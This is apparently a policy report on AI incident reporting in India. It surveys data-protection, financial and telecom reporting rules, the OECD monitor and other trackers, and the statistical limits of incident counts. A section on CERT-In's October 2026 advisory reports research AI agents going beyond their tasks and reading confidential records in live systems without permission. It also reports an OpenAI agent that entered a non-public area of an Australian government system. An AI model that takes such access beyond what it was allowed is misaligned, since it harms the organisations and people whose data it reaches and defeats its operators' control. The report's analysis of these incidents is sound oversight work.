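The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 will require organisations to report data breaches to the people affected as well as to an authority. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to prepare for the main duties, so breach notices are due to start in May 2027.

An organisation that discovers a breach will have to inform every affected person and the Data Protection Board without delay. It then has 72 hours to send the board a fuller account, including the cause and the remedy, unless the board allows more time. Breaches of any size count, even a single misdirected medical file. The penalty for failing to give notice can reach ₹200 crore (2 billion rupees).

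The duty falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, even if a contractor was at fault. In a case like CreditNirvana's, the lenders would have to notify borrowers, because CreditNirvana handles the data on the lenders' behalf. The company fixed its flaws almost a year before the duty is due to start, so the Act gave those borrowers no right to be told about the exposure.

Some AI failures clearly fall under these rules, such as a bank's chatbot revealing one customer's debts to another. Agarwal and Nene add the case of a model trained on badly anonymised records, which could let someone identify the people in them.

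A wrong decision alone probably isn't a breach under the Act, which defines a breach as unauthorised processing, or an accidental event such as disclosure or loss, that compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of personal data. When Samagra Vedika confused two men with similar names, the software drew a false conclusion from records that nobody had stolen or altered.

The Act also requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and complete if they are likely to use it to make a decision about someone. Once that duty takes effect, a person in Bee's position might be able to rely on it in a complaint. But an organisation that discovers it has based decisions on inaccurate data doesn't have to report this to anyone, even if thousands of people lost a benefit.

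### Finance

Banks have had to report unusual cybersecurity incidents to the RBI since 2016, normally within two to six hours. The plan for reporting AI failures isn't binding. It comes from the *Framework for Responsible and Ethical Enablement of Artificial Intelligence* (FREE-AI), which an RBI committee chaired by Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a computer scientist at IIT Bombay, published in August 2025.

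The committee recommended that financial regulators set up a dedicated system for reporting AI incidents, covering the institutions they regulate and fintech companies. The lending model that rejected shopkeepers could qualify if the final definition includes unfair decisions, since an incident would not need to involve an attack or a leak. The committee also wanted each institution to keep an inventory of its AI systems. A bank that learned of a fault in one model could then check where else it was using that model.

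FREE-AI is also more specific than the Guidelines about what an institution gains by reporting. Its "tolerant" stance towards first errors would apply only to institutions that had followed safety measures, including incident reporting. Repeat offenders, grossly negligent institutions and those that failed to fix the problem would lose this leniency. Even institutions treated leniently would remain liable for their customers' losses.

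This arrangement is sensible because it gives the bank a reason to report and lets the shopkeepers keep their right to compensation. It would work less well for a bank that expects several faults, because the leniency covers only the first. The committee's recommendations don't bind banks until the RBI turns them into directions, and it is unclear how much of the report the RBI has since put into force.

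SEBI, by contrast, has a working portal, but only for cybersecurity. Its August 2024 framework requires exchanges, brokers, mutual funds and other regulated firms to notify it of cyber incidents within six hours. On 17 August 2026 it launched a revamped reporting portal and a second portal, the Cyber Suraksha Portal, which Business Standard's *Sebi launches portals to strengthen cybersecurity incident reporting* (2026) describes as a central hub for sharing information.

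SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said an incident at one organisation can spread through vendors, technology platforms and other connected institutions, according to Prokerala's *SEBI launches two portals to bolster cybersecurity, incident reporting across securities market* (2026). His argument also supports a national AI database. Separate portals for reporting incidents and sharing information would suit AI incidents too. A broker could report a failure in confidence, and SEBI could warn other brokers without naming the first.

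The revamped portal follows the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), a standard from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation. FIRE gives authorities a common set of fields, so a bank operating in several countries doesn't have to describe the same incident differently in each. It also lets a firm send an initial notice with what it knows, update it, and file a final report once it understands the cause. Staged reporting would suit AI failures, because a firm may see the harm weeks before it finds the fault in the model.

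FIRE covers operational incidents, including failures without an attacker. SEBI's portal is narrower because it is for cybersecurity incidents. If a coding error led an automated adviser to recommend risky funds to pensioners, the firm could probably describe the event in FIRE's format but would have no duty to report it through the portal. SEBI could close much of this gap by widening the list of reportable events, without designing a new form.

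In 2019 SEBI told brokers, funds and other market firms to file regular returns listing the AI and machine-learning systems they use. These returns show which firms rely on AI, and so roughly where to look for incidents, but they don't record when those systems fail.

A single incident can already require several reports. If hackers stole customer records from a broker's AI assistant, the broker would have to notify SEBI and CERT-In within six hours. From May 2027 it would also have to notify the Data Protection Board and every affected customer. A separate form for the AI database would add another task during an emergency, and the broker could easily skip it if it were voluntary. It would be better to ask on the existing forms whether an AI system was involved, and forward copies of the relevant reports to the database.

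### Telecoms and the gap in the law

The most detailed study of gaps in India's incident reporting rules concerns telecoms. Agarwal and Nene reviewed the main rules and found that each covers only security or personal data. The telecom cybersecurity rules of 2024, for instance, give companies six hours to report an incident, but define an incident as an event with a "real or potential risk on telecom cyber security". The rules for critical telecom infrastructure have the same deadline and the same limit. The Telecommunications Act of 2023, under which the government issued both sets of rules, doesn't mention AI.

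CERT-In's rules overlap with AI failures in one respect. Agarwal and Nene point out that the 2013 rules, which established the duty to report, cover events that impair a system's availability. They would therefore cover an AI fault that shut down a whole network, but not a model that gave one group of customers slower service that was still usable, or one whose performance declined gradually as people's habits changed. The 2022 directions don't change this.

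Other failures on their list are easy to imagine:

- maintenance software overlooks equipment that is about to fail;
- a model schedules network reboots for the busiest time of day;
- after an outage, the software restores service in the wrong order and leaves the neediest users waiting;
- a spam filter blocks genuine messages.

These examples are plausible, but they are not documented Indian cases. Agarwal and Nene acknowledge that evidence about AI failures in Indian telecoms is scarce, partly because nobody has to report them. Their paper is good evidence of a gap in the law, but it can't show how much harm goes unreported as a result.

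They want reporting to be mandatory, so they would widen the legal definition of a reportable incident and have an existing organisation collect the reports. This "nodal agency" would write the reporting guidelines, maintain an anonymised database, work with companies and universities to study recurring faults, and penalise companies that failed to report.

Agarwal and Nene want an existing organisation to run the database because a new one would fragment oversight further. They argue that a government department might lack the expertise and have conflicts of interest, while companies might not trust a private body with sensitive data. They prefer a specialised technical organisation under some government oversight, and suggest TRAI or TEC, the standards body behind the telecom schema.

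TRAI seems the better choice. TEC has the technical expertise, but it is part of the telecoms department, which also oversees the state-owned operator BSNL, and TEC would have to judge BSNL's failures. TRAI is a separate statutory regulator and already sets standards for telecom service quality, where many of these failures would show up. It could still use TEC's schema.

TRAI has since proposed that telecom companies such as Airtel, Jio and Vodafone report serious AI failures to it, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (31 October 2026). The companies would be directly answerable for anything that goes wrong with the AI in their networks and services, including AI they buy from vendors. This is still a proposal, so telecom companies don't yet have to report a failure that involves neither security nor personal data.

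The word "serious" could exclude much of what Agarwal and Nene want to capture. They make a similar criticism of the EU's AI Act, which counts infrastructure incidents only when they cause a "serious and irreversible disruption". A model that degrades call quality in one district slightly more each month may never cause a serious failure on any particular day. TRAI could deal with this by measuring how many customers a fault affects and for how long, as well as how badly it affects each one.

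The rule on vendors is probably the most useful part of the proposal. Without it, an operator that buys a network model might blame the vendor, while the vendor could say that it has no customers of its own to answer to. Making the operator answerable gives it a reason to demand contracts that require vendors to warn it promptly of faults. But the operator still can't report a fault that only the vendor knows about and doesn't disclose. A direct reporting duty on vendors would help, though TRAI might find it hard to enforce against a foreign software company that it doesn't license.

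### The CERT-In disclosures of October 2026

Late on 15 October 2026, CERT-In announced that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, had entered the live systems of Indian organisations without permission. Developers had been running the agents for research and evaluation. The agents went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records containing personal data and confidential material, according to The New Indian Express' *AI agents access confidential data, India's cybersecurity agency issues 'critical' alert* (2026).

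None of the organisations had noticed the access. In every case, the developer discovered it during an internal review and voluntarily told the authorities. CERT-In then issued an advisory, "AI Agents as Attack Vectors", rated "critical".

It was India's first official account of this kind, according to *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (The Straits Times, 2026). *What AI Agent Attacks Mean for India's Cyberspace* (Goswamy, 2026) calls the incident the first India has disclosed in which an AI agent, rather than a human, carried out the cyberattack.

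The advisory also covered separate attacks that CERT-In found through its own investigations. Criminals were using freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. Attacks that once took days from first entry to final damage now took a few hours. When victims fixed only some of the weaknesses, the attackers returned within days and did more damage.

The two sets of cases belong in different categories because the criminals' tools did what their users wanted, whereas the developers' agents did something nobody had authorised. Both would count as AI incidents under the OECD's definition if the access caused harm. The glossary in the Guidelines would cover the developers' agents but arguably not the criminals' tools. The agents are also a clearer example of an AI incident than the CreditNirvana exposure, because they took the harmful action themselves.

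CERT-In didn't name the developers or the affected organisations. Deshmukh (2026), in *オーストラリアに続きインドでも、AIエージェントによる不正アクセスが発覚*, a Japanese retelling of an article from The Hindu, adds that CERT-In didn't give the industries or the dates either. It also didn't make clear whether anyone had told the affected organisations, or whether the personal data belonged to Indian citizens. A search of the leading developers' public statements found no mention of Indian systems.

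Some of this secrecy is reasonable. An organisation could attract more attacks if CERT-In named it before it had secured its systems, and developers might disclose less next time if their first disclosure brought bad publicity. But neither risk justifies withholding the number of organisations, their industries or the month of each incident. If nobody told the affected organisations, they couldn't warn the people whose records the agents had read.

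Australians learned more about a similar incident in their country. OpenAI had asked an agent to research public spending in part of Australia, and when the agent met an obstacle, it entered a non-public area of a government system. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI apologised. According to Deshmukh, OpenAI published its account after an investigation prompted by an earlier incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The disclosure was therefore only partly voluntary, because OpenAI was already under scrutiny over another incident.

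India can take some comfort from the October disclosures, which show that developers will sometimes report their own failures without a legal duty. But the disclosures don't show how many developers have searched their records for such failures, or how many found one and didn't report it. The developers who reported may also have expected the facts to emerge anyway, after the widely reported incidents abroad.

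The case also exposes a weakness in India's reporting rules, which mostly rely on the breached organisation to report the breach. These organisations had noticed nothing, so CERT-In's six-hour deadline could not start until someone told them. The developers could discover the breaches by reviewing what their own agents had done.

Whether the developers also had a duty to report is less clear. Press accounts describe their disclosures as voluntary. CERT-In's directions apply broadly to companies and service providers, including, CERT-In has said, foreign businesses serving Indian users. One could therefore argue that a developer with Indian customers must report what its agent did to an Indian company. But the directions were written with victims in mind, and a developer that reports an intrusion by its own agent may be admitting to unauthorised access. The government should explicitly require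 developers to report such cases to CERT-In within a fixed time of discovering them, and require CERT-In to pass the warning on to the organisations concerned.

That change wouldn't require a new database. CERT-In received these reports, recognised a common problem, warned other organisations, and advised developers to block outside network access by default when testing agents. For security incidents, collecting the same reports again in a national AI database would add little. The database would be more useful for publishing what CERT-In left out, such as the number of organisations, their industries, and how long each intrusion went unnoticed. This could be done without naming anyone.

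The case for a new channel is stronger for failures unrelated to security. Suppose the same developers' internal reviews had found that a model used by Indian hospitals gave worse medical advice in Tamil than in English. The hospitals might not have noticed this either, since each would see only its own patients. Neither CERT-In's rules nor the data protection law would cover the problem. A developer could disclose it to each hospital it knew of, but no Indian authority would be responsible for receiving the report and finding the other hospitals.

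## How the OECD monitor and other trackers work, and what they record about India

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the model for the Indian database, uses language models to find incidents in the news. The Indian system would rely on submitted reports instead, so the two would record different incidents and count them differently.

### From news article to entry

According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the articles come from Event Registry, a news intelligence platform that processes over 150,000 of them a day. (The OECD's launch announcement gave 150,000 as the number of news sources, with more than a million stories a day.)

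Suppose several Indian newspapers report that a bank's credit model is rejecting shopkeepers. The story would go through five steps.

1. Event Registry groups the articles into one "event" and tags it with concepts such as machine learning or facial recognition. The monitor retrieves only events with AI-related tags, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of the event and discards it if it seems irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, labels the remaining events as incidents, hazards or unrelated.
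3. The models repeat the exercise on the text of each article, and the event takes the most common label. If two of three articles only warn that the model might reject shopkeepers, the event becomes a hazard, even if the third interviews people who lost loans.
4. Another model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, industry and type of harm. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by each outlet's ranking in its own country.
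5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries. The model o3-mini then decides whether the story belongs with any of them or needs a new entry.

A story that blames a "computer error" and never mentions AI might not get past the first step. The monitor also collects articles for only four days after an event. If the RBI fined the bank two months later, the articles about the fine would probably become a second incident, a problem the OECD acknowledges.

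The OECD doesn't describe any human review of entries, and it doesn't independently verify the news reports. According to OECD's *Event Registry data*, it used an older method before November 2024, which included scoring how negative an article's first five sentences were. It has been relabelling the older entries with the current method.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,533 incidents and hazards on 2 December 2026, up from about 14,245 on 9 April, an increase of roughly 22 a day. (The methodology page gives two other rates, around 10 a day in one place and an average of 30 in another.) *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reported 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when the total stood at 14,530, so more than a third of the entries concerned harm that had not happened.

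Some of the labels are wrong. In April the monitor classed the rescue of an American pilot in Iran as an AI incident, on the grounds that an AI system had prevented an injury. It also counted a police system in Istanbul that helped catch 325 suspected drug traffickers. The explanations attached to the December entries mention a separate category for beneficial uses, so the OECD may have fixed this problem.

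The OECD monitor's 20 newest entries on 2 December included a plan to put a data centre in orbit, which it labelled a hazard. Two entries covered what appears to be a single breach of Canadian government networks, and one of them combined it with a British test on a simulated network. These entries support the CeRAI paper's criticism of the monitor's labels, but they are too few to give an error rate.

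In April the OECD described its tool as a monitor of "incidents and hazards from public sources", but by December it was calling it a "media discourse monitor", which is more accurate. The monitor is well suited to studying what the press pays attention to. For example, the OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks how each theme's share of coverage changes.

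### What each system would miss

Mengesha and colleagues list the steps by which an incident reaches a public tracker. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and pass the record to someone who will report it. The tracker then has to pick up the report and judge that it fits its definition. A shocking answer from an American chatbot easily gets through all these steps. Their example of a case that rarely does is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes until the company replaces it, without anyone having named the problem.

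A reporting system could catch that case much earlier, because the bank's staff may see the pattern long before a journalist does. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, acknowledges that incidents known only inside companies and government bodies were missing or under-represented because few are disclosed. Most near misses are likely to go unrecorded too. For example, a tumour that an AI tool misses and a radiologist catches is unlikely to make the news.

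Press records also tend to lack the operator's account. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) studied 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database and found that only 48 had a tagged response, meaning an acknowledgement from the developer, the deployer or another party. The response note that Raju and Ravindran want from a bank would therefore usually add information that press records lack.

But the press is better at finding what organisations would rather hide. Telangana's officials defended Samagra Vedika and refused to release its source code, so they were unlikely to report it to a voluntary database, but journalists still found Bismillah Bee's case. The monitor also covers other countries, so an Indian hospital could learn of problems with a foreign product before it fails in India.

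The two methods can work together, as when AI agents entered Indian organisations' systems. The press could spread the warning only because the developers had reported to CERT-In. But journalists knew only what CERT-In had released, so a news-based tracker might well record one event where CERT-In knew of several.

The OECD monitor's totals should not be compared with those of the proposed Indian database, partly because the two would count different things. The monitor counts stories, which vary enormously in scope. One entry from 30 November covers UN findings on the sexual exploitation of girls over several years, and another from the next day covers one fake picture of an Egyptian actress. The Indian database would count reports, or faults if its staff merged reports about the same fault.

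Duplicates make the comparison worse. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which chatbots encouraged American users to harm themselves, or failed to discourage them. An automated search found 77 matching entries in the monitor for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and articles about the general problem, three individual cases remained. If India had received ten confirmed reports of the same kind that year, the problem would look much smaller there than in the United States when compared with the 77 entries, but larger when compared with the three cases.

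### The other trackers

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers and human editors. People send in mostly news articles, along with some court filings, academic papers and social media posts. By the time of Mengesha and colleagues' study, the database had received 5,866 submissions and recorded 1,460 incidents. 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the submissions, mostly after happening to read about an incident.

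The database gives each incident a number and attaches all the reports about it. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020) gives the early example of incident 3, which grouped 18 reports on the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8. The database accepts alleged harms and near misses, and has a separate category for harms that haven't yet occurred. It calls an event a "variant" if its causes and harms are similar to those of an earlier incident. If a second bank had the same fault in the same credit model, India could record it as a variant.

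AIAAIC's definition of an incident, as Agarwal and Nene quote it, describes a "sudden" event that "becomes public". A harm reported confidentially to an Indian regulator would therefore fall outside it, however serious. A bias that developed gradually arguably would too.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to reclassify entries from the AI Incident Database under MIT's own categories of risk and harm. It collects no incidents itself, so adding its total to the AI Incident Database's would count the same incidents twice. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI incident classification* gives two reasons for automating such classification. Software can process a growing number of reports, and it can apply a new taxonomy to old records. The second reason would matter to India if it adopted its own categories after collecting its first few hundred cases.

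MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, runs a closed scheme. Organisations submit incidents involving AI systems, and approved members receive anonymised information about one another's cases. The scheme grew out of MITRE's work on attacks against AI, so its main audience is security teams. It is the closest of all the trackers to the confidential channel Indian companies would probably want, but the public can't use it to check what is going wrong.

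| System | How cases arrive | Who classifies them | Who can read them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD monitor | Automatic search of news | Language models | Anyone |
| AI Incident Database | Submissions, mostly of news articles | Human editors | Anyone |
| AIAAIC | Submissions and public sources | Human editors | Anyone |
| MIT tracker | Copied from the AI Incident Database | A language model | Anyone |
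| MITRE scheme | Confidential submissions | MITRE | Members |
| Proposed Indian database | Reports from organisations and, under the Guidelines, individuals | Undecided | Undecided |

Raju and Ravindran's main criticism is that none of the seven databases they surveyed can compel anyone to report. This fits what these trackers publish about their methods. Their paper is less reliable on what each database contains. It names MIT's AI Risk Repository as one of the most popular incident databases, but the repository catalogues risks that researchers have described, whether or not they have ever caused harm. The MIT tracker, a related project, covers actual incidents.

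### Matching reports to incidents

Every tracker has to check whether a new report describes an incident it has already recorded. Editors at the AI Incident Database do this by hand. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether software could help them.

Russo and colleagues' system turns the title and text of each report into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares this list with those for every known incident and shows the editor the incidents ranked by similarity. The researchers trained and tested several models on 3,805 reports that editors had already linked to 815 incidents. The best model put the right incident in the top three for 98% of the test reports. With only the titles, its success rate was 77%. The rate for a conventional keyword search was 58%. The researchers ran everything on one computer with a consumer graphics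 card, so cost wouldn't be much of an obstacle.

This is a strong result for sorting news, but India's problem is harder. Newspaper articles about the same event usually share names, places and dates, whereas a shopkeeper's two-line complaint might include none of these. The test also didn't show whether the software can recognise a new incident, because every report in it belonged to one already on the list. Russo and colleagues haven't tried the software in the database's day-to-day editing.

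Anonymity would also make it harder to match reports. Under the CeRAI process, an editor removes the bank's name before publication, and the name is probably the best clue that two reports belong together. The software would have to compare the original reports inside the secure part of the system.

The rule for merging reports can matter even more than the software. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a project at a Beijing university, used software to identify 264,776 reports of specific AI incidents, mostly from Chinese and English news. The researchers first counted reports A, B and C as one incident if A matched B and B matched C, even if A did not match C. This rule merged more than 260,000 reports into a single "incident". They then required every report in a group to match every other, and got 54,386 incidents.

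The strict rule, by contrast, overcounts, producing 476 incidents from a test set with 351 known ones. If an Indian operator published a total without its merging rule, the total would be nearly meaningless.

### How much of India the trackers cover

The AI Incident Database is easier to search for Indian cases because it tags the people each incident harmed. On 24 November 2026, its *General public of India* page listed 17 incidents, with incident numbers as high as 1743. Fifteen involved deepfakes, cloned voices or other synthetic media. Six of these were investment scams, including one in which a woman in Bengaluru allegedly lost ₹3.75 crore (about $425,000) after seeing a fake video of the spiritual leader Sadhguru.

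The other two cases involved ChatGPT. In one, from Hyderabad, a kidney-transplant patient reportedly stopped taking prescribed medication on a chatbot's advice and lost the transplant, and a man with diabetes fell seriously ill after following a salt-free diet it suggested. In the other, a suspect in the 2025 bombing near Delhi's Red Fort allegedly asked ChatGPT for help with explosives.

Two more tags in the AI Incident Database add four incidents. The *Indian voters* page lists two cases of election deepfakes and an app that allegedly manipulated social media trends, and the *Indian electorate* page lists another case of election deepfakes. This brings the total to at least 21 Indian incidents, a little over 1% of the database, while India has more than a sixth of the world's people. The true figure is probably higher, because some Indian cases may be tagged only with a city, a company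 or a particular group of victims.

None of the 21 concerns a decision about welfare, lending or hiring. The 17 incidents on the main Indian page have only 23 reports between them, and 13 have just one. The 962 incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* averaged almost five reports each.

There is no reliable Indian total for the OECD monitor. Its front page doesn't give one, and a count filtered by country would include all the duplicates and labelling errors. The latest 20 entries are only a small sample. On 9 April 2026, two of them listed India as their country, and on 2 December none did. One of the two, classed as a hazard, was about the government's approval of an autonomous rescue drone for the air force. The other, classed as an incident, was about layoffs at companies such as Oracle, Google and Meta. Neither is the kind of case that Sood's office described.

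The country label can also hide Indian cases. The entry that combined the Canadian breach with the British test was labelled only "United Kingdom", so a global failure that affected Indian users might likewise appear only under the United States.

There is also no usable count of the languages behind these entries. The AI Incident Database's Indian pages don't give the language of each report, and the monitor writes its summaries in English even when the story comes from Brazil or Egypt. The AI Incident Database has long acknowledged a language bias. It said in *The first taxonomy of AI incidents* that its submitters came largely from the English-speaking world and that the database was then only in English. It later began adding languages one at a time, starting with Spanish, as its *Multilingual incident reporting* describes. Some contributors now use automatic translation to find cases,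 according to Mengesha and colleagues, but this depends on a few people's efforts.

The RiskNet data show how much the choice of sources can matter. About two-thirds of its reports of specific incidents came from a single licensed collection of negative Chinese-language news about AI. The researchers had nothing comparable in Hindi, Tamil or Bengali, so the high share of Chinese reports doesn't mean that China has most of the world's AI incidents.

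Africa provides the best comparison with India. The AI Incident Database's *Strengthening AI incident monitoring and reporting in Africa for global AI safety* reports that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database from February 2020 to July 2026. Most were deepfakes, scams and fraud, much like the Indian entries. The Indian entries are weak evidence about which AI harms are most common, because a fake video of a celebrity is unusually easy to notice, whereas a rejected loan applicant may not know that software made the decision. Synthetic media may still be the most common AI harm in both places.

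A search that focuses on India can find many more cases. *Key Findings*, a page from an online collection, describes 282 Indian incidents from 2021 to 2026, over 13 times the number found under the three tags. The collection is a weak source because it has no named author and includes misinformation that people wrote and recommendation algorithms only spread. Even if half its cases didn't qualify, the international trackers would still be missing most of the rest.

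### Importing, exporting or staying separate

Raju and Ravindran want the Indian database to combine human reports with automatic collection from news, legal documents, web alerts and existing global databases. Importing from the AI Incident Database would be fairly easy, since anyone can download all of it. The OECD monitor offers no bulk download, and its website limits users to 100 results at a time, so Mengesha and colleagues had to download their data in batches and join them together. The OECD also warns that it can't grant rights to the news articles in the monitor, so India could safely copy the facts and the links but not the articles.

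Zhang and colleagues' work suggests what a larger import would involve. They combined 9,561 reports from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC. They used software to find overlapping incidents, and people reviewed the results. The team then kept only reports that identified who was involved, the kind of incident, the AI system at fault, and a time or place. This left 6,124 reports about 1,752 incidents.

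The imported records would also need new labels to fit an Indian taxonomy, and software could do only part of that work. Zhang and colleagues used a model to label their whole dataset. Its labels matched those of human experts 94% of the time on whether an incident happened before or after an AI system's release, but only 54% of the time on which of the EU's four risk levels applied. Indian analysts would have to judge severity themselves, which is manageable for 21 incidents but not for thousands.

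Scanning the Indian press directly would probably find more incidents, but would also need staff. Zhang and colleagues had people label 2,000 randomly chosen news reports about AI. Of these, 193 described a specific incident, 407 discussed risks in general, and the other 1,400 did neither. Their software found about three-quarters of the 193.

India should mark any records it imports as coming from public sources and leave them out of its count of submitted reports. Otherwise a burst of news stories about deepfakes would look like a sudden rise in reporting by companies.

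Exporting India's incident records would help other countries learn from Indian failures. The OECD calls for consistent, interoperable reporting worldwide on its *AI Incidents* page, and is developing an open submission process based on its common reporting framework. India could base its form on that framework without asking permission, because Perset and colleagues published it under a licence that allows adaptation with credit.

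Confidentiality would be an obstacle to exporting Indian records to the OECD monitor, because the framework's seven mandatory criteria include supporting material and information about the submitter, which a confidential system would withhold. The OECD would have to accept the Indian operator as the submitter and a summary in place of the evidence. Each exported record would also need a permanent ID so that the monitor could link it to any news entry on the same incident instead of counting the incident twice.

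Companies would have to know about the export before reporting anything. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to the monitor, so a reader might match an anonymous Indian record to a published order that names the bank. Exporting only closed cases, without the exact date or district, would reduce that risk.

India could instead keep its database entirely separate. This would need no foreign agreements and would best protect confidential reports. But Indian analysts would have to look up foreign incidents by hand, and a hospital in Kenya or Brazil could not use India's records to learn from a failure in Chennai.

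A mixed arrangement looks most practical. India would keep confidential reports in its own system, add the incident numbers of related public entries without copying their contents, and export short, anonymised records of closed cases. The main requirement is to include the OECD's fields in the Indian form from the start, because converting years of incompatible records later would be much more work.

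## What the data could and could not show

MeitY's committee wants the database to show what kinds of harm AI causes in India, how AI contributes to them, when they usually occur and what their main causes are. This information would inform a risk framework designed for India and help policymakers spot emerging risks. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026), a risk framework from Ashoka University, describes India's record of documented AI harms as "currently insufficient".

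To assess a risk, analysts need to know how severe the harm would be and how likely it is. Aggarwal and colleagues think analysts can assess the severity of AI harms rigorously but often can't estimate their probability. More incident reports would help mainly with severity, because a good report describes one failure in detail but reveals little about how many others there were.

### Why reports can rise while incidents fall

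The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = incidents × share noticed × share of those reported

An incident would enter the database only if someone noticed it and someone reported it. The figures below are invented, and each incident counts once, however many people report it.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidents | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share noticed | 20% | 40% |
| Share of those reported | 10% | 25% |
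| Reports | 20 | 80 |

Reports quadruple while incidents fall by a fifth. This could happen if an awareness campaign and a simpler reporting form led people to report more of the incidents that occur. A minister who saw only the last row might wrongly conclude that AI had become four times as dangerous.

In the CeRAI paper, Raju and Ravindran present a chart of reported incidents since 2010 as "a drastic increase in AI incidents". Incidents probably have increased, since far more people now use AI, but a chart of reports can't show by how much.

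If the two shares stayed constant, the trend in reports would match the trend in incidents. A rise from 20 reports to 40 would mean that incidents had doubled, whether 2% or 20% of them reached the database. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals partly for this reason. But the shares are bound to change as companies learn about a new database and more regulators join. The Indian trend would therefore be least reliable in the first few years, when the government would probably be deciding whether to make reporting mandatory.

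The share of incidents that gets reported also differs between kinds of harm. *Safe by Benchmark* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone can report. A risk framework based on report counts would therefore rank harms partly by how easy they are to see.

Underreporting also makes comparisons between companies unreliable. Suppose two banks each make 100,000 lending decisions, and the database receives reports of 40 incidents at the first and 20 at the second. If between 5% and 20% of incidents get reported, the first bank had 200 to 800 incidents and the second had 100 to 400. These ranges overlap, so the bank with fewer reports may have the worse model. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends a formal version of this approach, in which the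 range widens as the share of unreported incidents grows. India's database operator could publish such ranges alongside its counts.

### The missing count of uses

Even a complete list of incidents would not give an error rate. Suppose one state's welfare software makes 10 million decisions a year and wrongly rejects 50 people, while another's makes 500,000 decisions and wrongly rejects 10. The first state has five times as many incidents, but its error rate is 5 per million decisions, compared with 20 in the second.

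*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that crash counts for self-driving cars are not estimates of risk without a measure such as the miles driven. Severe crashes are so rare that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate a difference in safety. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, links OpenAI to more of them than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Because ChatGPT is so widely used, one would expect a high count even if OpenAI's products were safer than average.

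India's best starting point is probably the register of public-sector AI that the CeRAI paper proposes. It would cover systems used in areas such as welfare, policing, healthcare and education. Each entry would describe the system's technical specifications, users, operating context, known limitations, data flows and connections to other systems. Raju and Ravindran want the register to help people recognise AI incidents and understand how a system might fail.

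The database's proposed fields don't include the number of decisions each system makes. Adding that number would let analysts calculate rates of reported harm, and it shouldn't be much work for a welfare department, which presumably knows how many applications it processed. The rates would still leave out unreported incidents.

The register would also need to specify whether it counts errors or the people affected by them. Suppose a facial recognition system checks pensioners every month and wrongly rejects one in every 1,000 checks. If the errors fall at random, about 1.2% of pensioners will be rejected at least once a year. A pensions minister should care about that yearly figure, though an engineer might care more about the error rate per check.

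Counts of private use are harder to get. SEBI's returns list the AI systems that market firms use, and the RBI's committee recommended similar inventories for lenders, but a list of systems doesn't show how often anyone uses them. *Quantifying Automation Risk* suggests getting audit data directly from the organisations that deploy AI.

No one could count fraud reliably. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to classify trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't declare their attempts and failed attacks go unreported. Most of the Indian cases in the AI Incident Database involve deepfakes or other synthetic media, so India's database would have the most records about a harm whose rate is especially hard to estimate.

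### Recent attempts to estimate risk

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report their mileage every year and every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used these records to check what the AI Incident Database could show on its own.

The data showed very little. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for delays in news coverage raised it only to 0.20. The researchers also used each source to sort the months into six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sources gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

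A statistical test found five turning points in the official collision record, but only two of them appeared in the news-based AI Incident Database. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the database, because it included some cases from outside California and some involving Teslas under human supervision. Still, a regulator that relies on news reports could miss similar changes.

Abraham and colleagues then divided the database's incidents by the official mileage. The number of incidents was roughly flat, but the number per million miles fell, which shows how a flat count can hide a change in the rate. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so it is weak evidence that the cars became safer.

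The researchers had more success reading the individual reports. Using their knowledge of the industry, they identified Waymo's first incident in California, Cruise's expansion there and its later withdrawal as the main changes in exposure. They conclude that expert panels could make useful judgements where formulas fail. These researchers had already analysed the official data, so I would be more convinced by a panel that had not seen it. One of them, Sean McGregor, heads the organisation behind the AI Incident Database. In his slides for a US government workshop, he describes estimating current risk this way as possible but "super hard" (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

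Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure harm per use among people in the United States who sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated that the number of these conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. Total harm therefore increased, but the share of conversations that were harmful fell from 60% to about a third.

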